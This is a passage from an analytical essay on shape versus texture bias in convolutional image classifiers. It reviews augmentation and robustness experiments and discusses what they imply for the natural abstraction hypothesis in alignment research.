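Augmentation changes both the features and the readout, and how much each contributes depends on the training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* provides the clearest evidence, comparing ResNet-50s trained in full with an ordinary ResNet-50 in which only the last layer was retrained.

| Training images | Part trained | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
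|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | whole network | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Stylised | last layer only | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Stylised | whole network | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | last layer only | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Both | whole network | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary | whole network | 20.5% | 76.8% |

With stylised images alone, a new readout raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the 60-point gain from training the whole network. The ordinary features evidently could not produce the rest, perhaps because pooling had already removed some of the shape information. With both kinds of images, the new readout achieved 9.2 of the 13.3 points, so most of this smaller shift was possible without new features, although each figure comes from a single network.

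The last row also shows that the most accurate of these networks lost its shape bias. Further training on ordinary photographs brought its score back to 20.5%. The paper suggests that this network still has good shape features but that its readout favours texture. Islam and colleagues' measurements give this little support. They estimated that a network given the same sequence of training had 376 shape neurons, compared with 349 in the ordinary network and 536 in the stylised one. It was also no better than the ordinary network at finding silhouettes in restyled images. Training on ordinary photographs seems to have undone much of the change in the features, as well as the shape bias.

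Milder augmentation can change the features too. SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary supervised training, when Hermann and colleagues froze its features and trained a new readout on them. They trained the readout on photographs with only light cropping and mirroring, so the difference must come from the features. They also trained a supervised network with SimCLR's augmentations, and its results suggest that the augmentations caused the difference.

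## Whether reliance on shape generalises better

If shape is the better guide to what an object is, networks that rely on it should cope better with images unlike their training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argued similarly that noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. Several results fit this argument, but the training that raised shape bias in those experiments usually changed other things too.

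### Detection, distortions and sketches

Geirhos and colleagues used their ResNet-50s as the starting point for object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object and names it. Under the score they used, mAP50, a box counts as a match if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The score is high when a program finds most of the objects and draws few wrong boxes.

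| Training images | Shape bias | Detection (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 81% | 70.6 |
| Both | 37% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | 23% | 75.1 |

The shape-bias scores in the last two rows are later measurements by Kim and colleagues.

Adding stylised images to the training data improved detection by up to 4.4 points. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the bounding boxes, which follow the outlines of objects. But the best detector started from a network with almost the same shape bias as the ordinary network, and the network with by far the highest shape bias did not improve detection. A preference for shape therefore can't explain the gain. Better use of shape might still explain it, because the network behind the best detector had a shape sensitivity of 0.68 on Kim's rebuilt test, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network.

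The network trained only on stylised images was also more accurate than the ordinary one on images with noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, although it had seen none of these distortions in training. It did no better on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because paintings contain too much fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

Training on both kinds of images reduced this weakness. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, it substantially lowered the error on 13 of them, including three kinds of blur. The overall error, measured relative to AlexNet's, fell from 76.7% to 69.3%.

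Hermann and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and on Stylized-ImageNet. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
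| + Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Accuracy on sketches rose by about eight points, a considerable gain for networks that never trained on drawings. However, colour distortion alone produced 5.7 of those points and only 6.3 of the 42.7 points by which shape bias rose. Sketches mostly lack colour, so a network that has learned to classify images without reliable colour has an advantage on them regardless of how it uses shape. In the last three rows, shape bias rises by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches does not change.

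### Separating stylisation from shape bias

Restyling images removes their usual texture but also makes the training images far more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using several kinds of altered image, including edge maps, which keep contours and discard texture. Each network trained first on the altered images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

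The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on corrupted photographs. The shape-bias column is calculated from the published counts with the usual formula.

| Altered images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
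| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues emphasise that a network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than one trained on stylised photographs, yet was much less robust. The comparison is less clear because they counted shape answers alone. Shape bias is usually measured as the proportion of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. By that measure, the network trained on stylised photographs has the higher shape bias, since it hardly ever gave a texture answer.

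Two other comparisons give the same result on either measure. Edge maps made the network choose shape far more often than ordinary training, but slightly lowered its accuracy on corrupted photographs. The blended images gave the best accuracy, with a fairly low shape bias. In ResNet-50, DenseNet and MobileNet, the blended images did about as well as stylised photographs or slightly worse, and edge maps never beat ordinary training.

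Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes a network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the same dataset worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. The results support the conclusion for corruptions such as noise and frost, which leave much of an object's texture in place. They are weaker evidence for drawings, where the texture is gone.

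A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks can fail on blurred images despite already having most of the features needed to recognise them. Mummadi and colleagues froze an ordinary network's filters and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the filters' responses. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The experiment does not measure robustness to new distortions, because the network was tested on the distortion it was trained on.

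### Correlations across many networks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They measured accuracy on four kinds of images: photographs like those in ImageNet, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, depictions such as sketches and cartoons, and images altered by adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes like those used in adversarial training.

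Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose. On the other tests, the relation depended on the training method. Adversarially trained networks had low accuracy at both extremes of shape bias and higher accuracy in between, and they did best on depictions and under attack at a shape bias of around 0.5. For the other networks, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on depictions and not at all with accuracy on corrupted photographs or under attack.

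Even the moderate correlation may arise partly because the depictions included Stylized-ImageNet, which some of the 48 networks had trained on. A link between shape bias and drawings is still plausible, as Gavrikov and Keuper say, because drawings lack the textures of photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper also found that networks able to extract a little information from very fine detail tended to do better on every type of test except adversarial attacks. This counts somewhat against the idea that a good classifier should ignore fine detail, although even the network best at using such detail could classify only about 9% of images from it alone. They warn that the networks may be relying on quirks that the test sets share.

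Kim and colleagues, who used many of the same ResNet-50s, also found a negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy across training recipes, but a positive one across architectures. The choice of networks probably explains the reversal. Among the recipes, adversarial training raises shape bias and tends to lower accuracy, while mixed augmentation raises accuracy and leaves shape bias slightly below the baseline. The architectures include BagNets, whose small windows limit both accuracy and the use of shape. BagNet-9 has an accuracy of 46.4% and a shape bias of 6.5%, compared with 77.3% and 50.4% for Inception v3. We can't infer from either correlation what would happen if a given network relied more on shape.

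The rebuilt benchmark, which measures recognition of isolated shapes and textures, gives more consistent results. Across recipes, the more accurate networks were more sensitive to both cues. The most accurate network reached 80.3% on ImageNet and scored 0.75 for shape and 0.74 for texture, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for the baseline.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, but it does not hold across convolutional architectures, where networks with larger receptive fields were better with shape and worse with texture. For example, ResNet-152 is far more accurate than BagNet-9 but has a lower texture sensitivity (0.52 against 0.72). The correlation across recipes may also arise simply because better classifiers recognise most altered images better.

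Shape bias can rise as a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, accuracy and sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, but shape bias on the original images increased.

If shape and texture are both useful, a classifier might do best by weighting them differently for each image. In *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) used a version of ImageNet balanced by category and found that shape information was not always superior. They then trained an additional component to adjust the contributions of different features for each image. Their method improved on earlier ones for corruptions, adversarial attacks, and changes of style and dataset.

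### Errors on natural photographs

Texture can mislead a classifier even in unaltered photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, studied ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers misclassify with high confidence. They had noticed that photographs wrongly labelled "honeycomb" had similar textures, although they showed unrelated objects.

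To test this idea on a larger scale, they gave a ResNet-50 artificial images of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which object classes it named. This gave each texture *i* a list *a*<sub>i</sub> of its associations with the 1,000 classes. A waffled texture, for instance, was strongly associated with "waffle iron". They then assigned each photograph *x* the texture with the highest value of

*p*(*x*) · *a*<sub>i</sub> / (‖*p*(*x*)‖ ‖*a*<sub>i</sub>‖),

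where *p*(*x*) is the network's list of class probabilities for the photograph. The value is high when the network responds to the photograph much as it responds to that texture.

By this method, more than 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A had a texture other than the usual one for their true class. Networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs when the class's usual texture was present. Hoak and colleagues conclude that misleading texture explains the confident errors.

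The method is partly circular, however, because it infers the texture from the network's own answer. Suppose a network labels a butterfly "honeycomb" because of the shape of its wings. The network's output then resembles its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method assigns the butterfly such a texture and counts a mismatch. An error with any cause could therefore look like a texture error. When ten students chose the best of four textures for ordinary photographs, they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The method therefore detects something visible, but the 90% figure is not an estimate of how many errors texture causes.

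In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, only strongly texture-biased networks improved substantially on ImageNet-A. This also counts against the idea that texture is the main problem in that dataset, because networks with a higher shape bias should then do better on it. The networks that improved were trained with modern recipes that raise accuracy in general, so their texture bias may not have helped, but a preference for shape was evidently not necessary.

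### Medical and satellite images

Most of this evidence concerns photographs of animals and everyday objects. In the second experiment of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues applied their suppression test to five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. They used a ResNet-50 throughout, with only random crops and mirroring as augmentation. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy:

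relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance).

With two equally common classes, a drop from 90% to 70% gives (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling the image reduced accuracy by far the most, while weakening texture or removing colour had little effect. The medical classifiers depended more on colour, and removing it greatly reduced accuracy on most datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Weakening texture caused moderate losses on tissue slides and blood cells but only small losses on skin lesions and retinas.

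The satellite-image classifiers lost the most performance when texture was weakened, and they also lost noticeably when colour was removed. Burgert and colleagues point out that many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by a repeated pattern rather than an outline. Scale may also explain part of the effect, because a house seen from above can be only a few pixels wide, so a filter meant to smooth texture may erase its shape as well.

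These results make it unlikely that shape is the most useful cue for every task. For a given task, the best cue also depends on how new images differ from the training images. In the earlier two-cue example, texture is right 90% of the time and shape 80%. If the new images are drawings in which texture is right only half the time, a classifier that follows shape does better, by 80% to 50%. If they instead show objects from unfamiliar angles and shape is right only 60% of the time, a classifier that follows texture does better, by 90% to 60%.

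The evidence for this dependence is strongest for photographs, where researchers changed the training and tested the networks on several kinds of new image. Even there, they rarely changed shape bias alone. For medical and satellite images, the suppression test shows which cues classifiers need on images from the same source, but not whether those cues remain reliable on images from other sources. A classifier that depends on the colour of stained tissue could fail on slides from a laboratory that uses a different stain. To find out whether relying on shape would generalise better, researchers would have to train networks to rely on different cues for the same medical task and test them on slides from other laboratories.

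## What the findings mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of learners, including people, arrive at approximately the same summaries of the world. A ResNet-50 and a person see photographs of the same animals, and the network is trained on human labels, but they disagree about an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. Two ResNet-50s can also disagree about it if one was trained on discoloured, blurred and noisy copies of the photographs. We need a more exact statement of the hypothesis to judge whether these disagreements count against it.

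### What the theorem guarantees

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, such as the states of two distant portions of a gas. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, a variable in the model that nobody observes directly. Alice and Bob may make identical predictions and still use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

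The answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the two observations are independent, so *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) · *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

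A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one portion from the motion of the molecules in a distant one.

The central theorem is that any redundant latent is a function of any mediating latent. For two observations, suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ equals both *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>). Given Λ, the observations are independent, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too. Λ′ is then independent of itself given Λ, so it cannot vary once Λ is fixed, and Λ therefore determines Λ′.

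If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers must be a function of his. Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and is a function of any mediating latent Bob might choose, it must be natural. Bob could choose *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub>, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority,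 compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess.

None of this proves that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited room for information should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a system that must not depend on any single input should tend to track it. These arguments are sensible but separate from the theorem. In *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work, Chan, Lang and Jenner had already pointed out that no theorem yet showed different learners converging.

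### Classifiers and the theorem's premises

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but networks trained with different augmentations learn different probabilities. In the earlier example with two classes, where texture is right 90% of the time and shape 80%, the two cues point to the same class in 74% of ordinary images. If every image gets a random texture, that share falls to 50%. A model that has learned how shape and texture go together in one set of images therefore makes wrong predictions about the other set.

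The theorem also assumes that Bob's latent explains everything the two observations have in common. A classifier does not need such a latent, because it is trained to give the right label and can do that without representing how the left half of a photograph relates to the right half. A model that generates whole images is closer to the agents in the theorem. Image generators have an unusually high shape bias when used as classifiers, but the noise in their training is a likely cause.

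So the theorem is compatible with the divergence between differently augmented networks but doesn't predict it. It does suggest a more generous reading of the cue-conflict test. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and fur nearly always occur together. The species is then roughly a natural latent over the two, because either one reveals it and, once it is known, the details of the outline tell you little more about the fur. Redundancy here means that the species can be identified by two functions, *f*<sub>1</sub> from the outline and *f*<sub>2</sub> from the fur, which agree on almost every photograph. They disagree on a cat with an elephant's skin, but such images have practically no probability in the data that people and networks learn from. The mathematics doesn't determine which function is right for these images, so a person and a network could share the concept "cat" and still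 classify them differently.

This reading helps only if the network has both functions. An ordinary ResNet-50 failed on most edge drawings, though people usually recognised them, so if it has a function from contours to species, that function is poor. It also gives the same label to a photograph of a cat and to a metamer that people can't recognise, which is hard to reconcile with the network sharing people's concept of a cat.

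The theorem also guarantees less than alignment researchers would want. Chan and colleagues object that information theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Their example is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Shape in a ResNet-50 is a much milder case, since a simple probe can decode it even where the network's answers follow texture. The guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's can hold whether Bob uses the information, encodes it in an easily decoded form without using it, or encodes it in a form that is practically impossible to decode.

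### Patches and viewpoints

In one illustration, Wentworth and Lorell divide a picture of a bike into small patches and observe that the bike's colour is redundant, because any one patch reveals it. They don't discuss shape and texture, but by the same reasoning texture is redundant across the patches of a cat's flank, almost by definition. The cat's outline isn't redundant in this sense, because no patch of the flank contains it.

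Other ways of dividing the observations give other answers. The table applies the definition informally to pairs of observations.

| Two observations | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Two patches of one cat's flank | clear from both | clear from neither |
| A cat seen from nearby and from far away | clear only from nearby | clear from both |
| A sharp and a badly blurred photograph of a cat | clear only from the sharp one | clear from both |
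| A tabby cat and a black cat | different | much the same |
| A leopard asleep and a leopard leaping | the same | very different outlines |

Shape does better in the second, third and fourth rows. It does best for rigid objects such as teapots, which keep the same three-dimensional form even though their outline changes with the viewpoint. Texture does better for animals that change their pose but keep the same coat. Baker and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their network followed shape more often for man-made objects than for animals.

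Texture meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent better than it meets the mediation condition, which requires the patches of a photograph to be independent of each other once the latent is known. If one patch shows a cat's left ear, another patch at a predictable distance probably shows the right one, and knowing the texture of the fur doesn't explain that. A latent that mediates between all the patches has to include the layout. Texture is nearly a natural latent for a field of gravel, but for a whole cat neither texture nor shape qualifies alone.

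Augmentation bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis because it creates images that a network has to treat as equivalent. When two altered copies of a photograph share a label, the network has to rely on features it can detect in both. Small random crops favour information that is repeated across patches of the image. Blur, noise and colour distortion imitate distance, bad light and poor eyesight, so they favour features that survive a change of viewing conditions. Most of the results from Hermann and colleagues fit this pattern. Harsher cropping lowered shape bias, and the three distortions raised it.

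If this account is right, Cutout should favour texture, because it can hide part of an animal's outline while leaving plenty of fur visible elsewhere. Cutout lowered shape bias with centre crops but slightly raised it with random crops. Both differences are close to the variation between training runs, so although the account fits the large effects, it remains untested on the small ones.

If this is right, "natural" always means natural relative to some division of the observations. Chan and colleagues made this objection in general terms. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Describing the system by their two positions gives redundant information, because either position is enough to determine the side. Physicists also use an equally good description, which gives the midpoint between the particles and the distance from one to the other. The side can't be determined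 from the distance, so the redundancy is gone, although the physical system is the same.

Wentworth replied that the locality of physical influences suggests how to divide the universe. An ordinary learner's senses would not provide a variable that mixes the states of five widely separated places. Locality may therefore rule out many artificial descriptions, but it doesn't settle whether to divide observations into patches or viewpoints. Two patches of one photograph are separate in space and two views of one cat are separate in time, so both divisions respect locality. Wentworth and Lorell later explicitly assumed that their agents agree on some way to break the observations into parts. For image classifiers, the engineer who wrote the augmentation code has partly settled that division in advance.

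### The case against the hypothesis

The simplest argument against the hypothesis is that small changes to data augmentation can reverse a classifier's bias. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, milder crops and a few distortions were enough to make a ResNet-50 follow shape more often than texture. Engineers routinely make such adjustments, usually to gain a little accuracy. If any competent learner would arrive at the same concept of "cat", one would not expect the cues a network uses to recognize cats to depend so much on image-processing settings.

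A second argument is that when a network does agree with people, the agreement partly reflects what its engineers already knew. Someone has to choose alterations that leave the label correct, which requires knowing the categories. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a handwritten "b" produces something like a "d". Discolouring a photograph is safe if the task is to tell dogs from cars but risky if it is to tell one breed from another. An engineer who trains a network to ignore colour and fine detail does so knowing that a grey or blurry cat is still a cat. In contrastive learning, the choice of augmentation even defines what counts as content.

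Hermann and colleagues and Lu and colleagues chose their training methods partly for the shape bias that resulted. Their experiments are a good way to find out what can shift a network towards shape, but they are poor evidence that learners drift towards human concepts unprompted.

The argument also applies to ImageNet's labels, since people chose them. A network trained to distinguish cats from elephants was given those categories, so neither its success nor its texture bias is much evidence of whether an unguided learner would form them.

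Still, human guidance can't account for all the agreement between classifiers and people. Gaussian noise was the most effective augmentation in the tests by Hermann and colleagues, and random numbers added to pixels contain no information about outlines. Using noise does depend on an engineer's judgement that a noisy picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but that is only weak guidance. The vision transformer with 22 billion parameters came close to human shape bias without any training designed to produce it.

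Networks can also converge on features that people don't use. All four networks in the original conflict test preferred texture, despite considerable differences in design. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post that reviews evidence on both sides, describes a more extreme example. Researchers altered a set of images so that only patterns meaningless to people could predict the labels. A network trained on those images still did well on normal ones, and so did networks of other designs. Such results support the claim that different learners find the same regularities, but count against the claim that people use those regularities too. Wentworth's original statement of the hypothesis includes both claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence that networks converge with each other for evidence that they converge with people.

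### Still images, confused abstractions and convolution

McDougall accepts that texture bias looks like a case of networks learning a different abstraction from ours, but does not think it refutes the hypothesis. Part of the defence draws on an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah about how understandable models are at different levels of ability. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes, in a "valley of confused abstractions". As models approach human ability, their concepts become recognisable again. Texture bias would then be a symptom of networks at the intermediate stage.

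More accurate architectures tend to have a higher shape bias, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. But a lack of capacity doesn't explain ResNet-50's texture bias, because training a network of the same size on different images brought its shape bias close to the human score.

The valley is also hard to test, because one can always say that a network that disagrees with people is in it and that a network that agrees is past it. A test would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on agreement with people. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, but networks with more shape bias tend to be more accurate when the comparison is across architectures and less accurate when it is across training recipes.

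The other part of McDougall's defence is that photographs are limited training data. People did not evolve by looking at still images, and McDougall remarks that someone who studied a leaping tiger's fur instead of noticing a large orange shape approaching would not have survived long. People also see a flat picture as a scene in depth, which an image classifier has no need to learn. McDougall argues that if a system lacks the kind of data people have, there is no reason to expect its abstractions to match theirs, and therefore predicts that models trained on video should be more likely to recognise shapes than models trained on images.

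The general point, that abstractions depend on the available data, is hard to dispute, but the diet experiments count against the specific explanation. Lu and colleagues used only still photographs and removed information from them, and their networks moved most of the way to the human score. An ordinary network evidently did not need motion or depth to prefer shape. Its photographs already contained enough information about shape, along with a lot of information about texture that happened to be useful.

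That shows only that video is unnecessary. The nearest evidence in this literature on whether it helps is the infant-camera study by Cai and colleagues. In that study, learning from a child's visual experience did not by itself produce a preference for shape, but the networks had very little footage, and the study didn't isolate the effect of motion.

The definition of a natural latent doesn't clearly favour McDougall's prediction either. A cat keeps both its outline and its fur from one frame to the next, and when it jumps, its fur changes less than its outline. But in video, unlike in still images, the parts of an object move together against a background that moves differently. This should help a learner separate objects from their surroundings, which may make outlines easier to extract. A clean test would be to train two models with the same architecture and augmentation, one on short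 clips and the other on the same frames in isolation, and test both on the conflict images.

Wentworth, commenting on McDougall's post, suggested instead that convolution causes the texture bias, because a method that slides the same filter over the whole image should be biased towards repeating patterns. This was a reasonable guess, but ResNet-50 preferred texture about as strongly when local attention replaced its convolutions. The guess may still hold in a weaker form, given the gap in shape bias between CLIP models built on transformers and those built on ResNets.

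Wentworth also makes a more fundamental claim in the same comment, that data should outweigh the effect of an extremely wide range of priors, or assumptions held before seeing any data. He was replying to McDougall, who had written that AI systems should develop abstractions like ours only if they start from similar priors.

That is true only if the data are more probable under some of the competing hypotheses than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner is choosing between two rules for a two-class problem. The label follows texture 90% of the time under one rule and shape 90% of the time under the other, and the starting odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the texture rule. An image whose cues agree is equally probable under both rules, so a million such images leave the odds at 4 to 1. But if the cues conflict and the label follows the shape, the image is nine times as probable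 under the shape rule, so one such image changes the odds to 9 to 4 in favour of shape.

A real classifier can combine the two cues instead of choosing between them, but it faces the same difficulty. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture rarely indicate different classes, so a classifier's initial preference for one cue can persist even after training on a very large dataset. Restyling produces hundreds of thousands of images in which they do. On this view, augmentation supplies the data that Wentworth's argument needs, and 1.28 million natural photographs did not supply enough of it.

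### One abstraction or a small shared set

McDougall's post also describes a distinction made by John Maxwell, another writer on alignment. In the unique version of the hypothesis, each thing has one definitive abstraction, and people and AI systems will both converge on it. In the useful version, the set of good abstractions is small enough that a capable system that tries many of them will probably find the ones people use. McDougall mentions Polynesian navigators, whose concepts a modern sailor would struggle to follow. This example is some evidence against the unique version, but it is compatible with the useful one if the sea and sky determine the range of workable concepts and each culture picks from that range.

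Texture bias is likewise a serious problem only for the unique version of the hypothesis. People can recognise textures well, and networks that prefer texture still contain information about shape. People and networks seem to share a small stock of cues but weight them differently.

One commenter on McDougall's post suggested that both versions could be kept if each thing has a single full abstraction and each learner acquires the part available through its senses and experience. "Cat" would then include an outline, a coat, a gait and much more, and a network trained on close crops would learn mainly the coat. This idea is attractive, but it weakens the unique version considerably, because two learners could acquire different parts of the same abstraction and have almost nothing in common.

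Chan and colleagues break the claim down further, which makes it easier to see where the evidence bears on it:

- Most learners use subsets of the same abstractions.
- These abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with clear gaps between one and the next.
- General-purpose learners are able to acquire all of them.
- People and machine-learning models both draw on this set.

The findings about shape and texture mildly support the first and fourth claims. The main exception is global shape. People easily find the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, but even the best network that Lu and colleagues tested missed most of them. The arrangement of a whole object may be an abstraction that people use and standard networks mostly lack. The cues that people and networks do share are weaker evidence for the hypothesis if they exclude the one people rely on most.

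The findings also pose a difficulty for the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. Chan and colleagues illustrate the claim with imagined systems that track a weighted sum of a gear's speed and its temperature. If every choice of weights were equally good, there would be a continuous range of abstractions and no reason for two systems to settle on the same one. According to the hypothesis, real systems instead track the speed, the temperature or both. Yet a classifier's evidence for "cat" does look like a weighted sum of shape and texture, and the weights seem to be adjustable. As Hermann and colleagues added one augmentation after another, shape bias rose step by step, with no sign of a gap.

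A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the mixing happens only in the final layer and that the features below it are separate and discrete. The experiments with retrained last layers support this for small shifts in shape bias but not for large ones, which required changes deeper in the network. Even a changed feature may still belong to a discrete set, or it may lie between members of that set. Shape bias is calculated only from the classifier's outputs, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

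Evidence from other parts of machine learning is just as mixed. McDougall counts a unit in CLIP as support for the hypothesis, because it responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". But a unit in an image classifier is evidence against it, because that unit responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, a combination for which people have no concept. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can often match up the internal representations of different networks. But they also cite a study in which some features appeared in only one network, and another in which networks with the same architecture and order of training data learned different representations.

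### What would count as evidence against it

The hypothesis predicts very little if a defender can attribute every failure to converge to some difference between the learners. *Abstractions are not Natural*, another LessWrong post, makes this objection through a series of examples. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. In a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, a player earns points for turning the top half black and the bottom half white. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, while one that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the points instead depend on the outer rim and the inner square, a short program will use those concepts.

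A defender of the hypothesis might dismiss all four cases because the learners differed in their senses, surroundings, constraints or goals, but according to the post, this would limit the hypothesis to learners that are alike in all these respects. That is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

The first reply under the post, from a defender of the hypothesis, concedes less than this. The defender agrees that learners need mostly the same environment, but says they don't need the same senses, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but they formed concepts of both once they had the instruments. The defender also says that learners don't need similar constraints and goals, and that a failure to converge when these differ would be "one of the most canonical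 things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided the constraints and goals reward fairly general abilities and the system actually acquires them.

This is a real commitment, so it matters what augmentation changes. If it changes the environment, the divergence it causes is not evidence against the hypothesis. If it changes the constraints or goals, the divergence is exactly the kind of evidence the reply requires. Augmentation fits either description. One can read the averaged loss that Chen, Dobriban and Lee derived as the old loss on new images, which means that a network trained on restyled photographs was trained in an environment where fur is meaningless. The same loss can also be read as a new loss on the old images, in which case the networks trained with and without augmentation had the same environment but different goals. Both readings describe the same calculation, so no experiment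 on the trained networks could favour one of them. Blur and greyscale can also be read as giving the network poorer eyesight.

The second reading seems more natural for mild augmentation. A slightly larger crop of a photograph is hardly a different environment, and a person shown both versions would not change their idea of a cat. Restyling photographs with random paintings more plausibly creates a different environment. On that view, the cropping results count somewhat against the hypothesis and the Stylized-ImageNet results hardly at all, although the Stylized-ImageNet effects are much larger. This is a judgement of degree, and the hypothesis does not yet include a way to measure how different two environments are.

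*Abstractions are not Natural* mentions a suggestion that would provide such a scale. The suggestion is that small changes in a learner's goals should produce only small changes in its abstractions, and that only an enormously different goal should produce very different ones. We could check this for image classifiers if we had one measure of distance between training recipes and another between sets of abstractions. Shape bias can't serve as the second measure because it compares answers to a special set of pictures, and a modest change in how classifiers weight two shared cues can change it greatly.

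The proviso about general abilities is a more convincing defence. Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is a narrow task, and a network limited to 9 × 9 pixel windows can do a surprising amount of it. According to the defender's reply, narrow systems should use only some of the natural abstractions, and texture could be the subset that this task rewards. According to a later comment in the thread, reasoning that takes little computation and is correct goes through natural abstractions. Recognising a cat by its fur takes little computation and, on ImageNet, is usually correct. But if a ResNet-50 is too narrow for its texture bias to count against the hypothesis, it is also too narrow for a shape bias produced by a change of augmentation to count as support.

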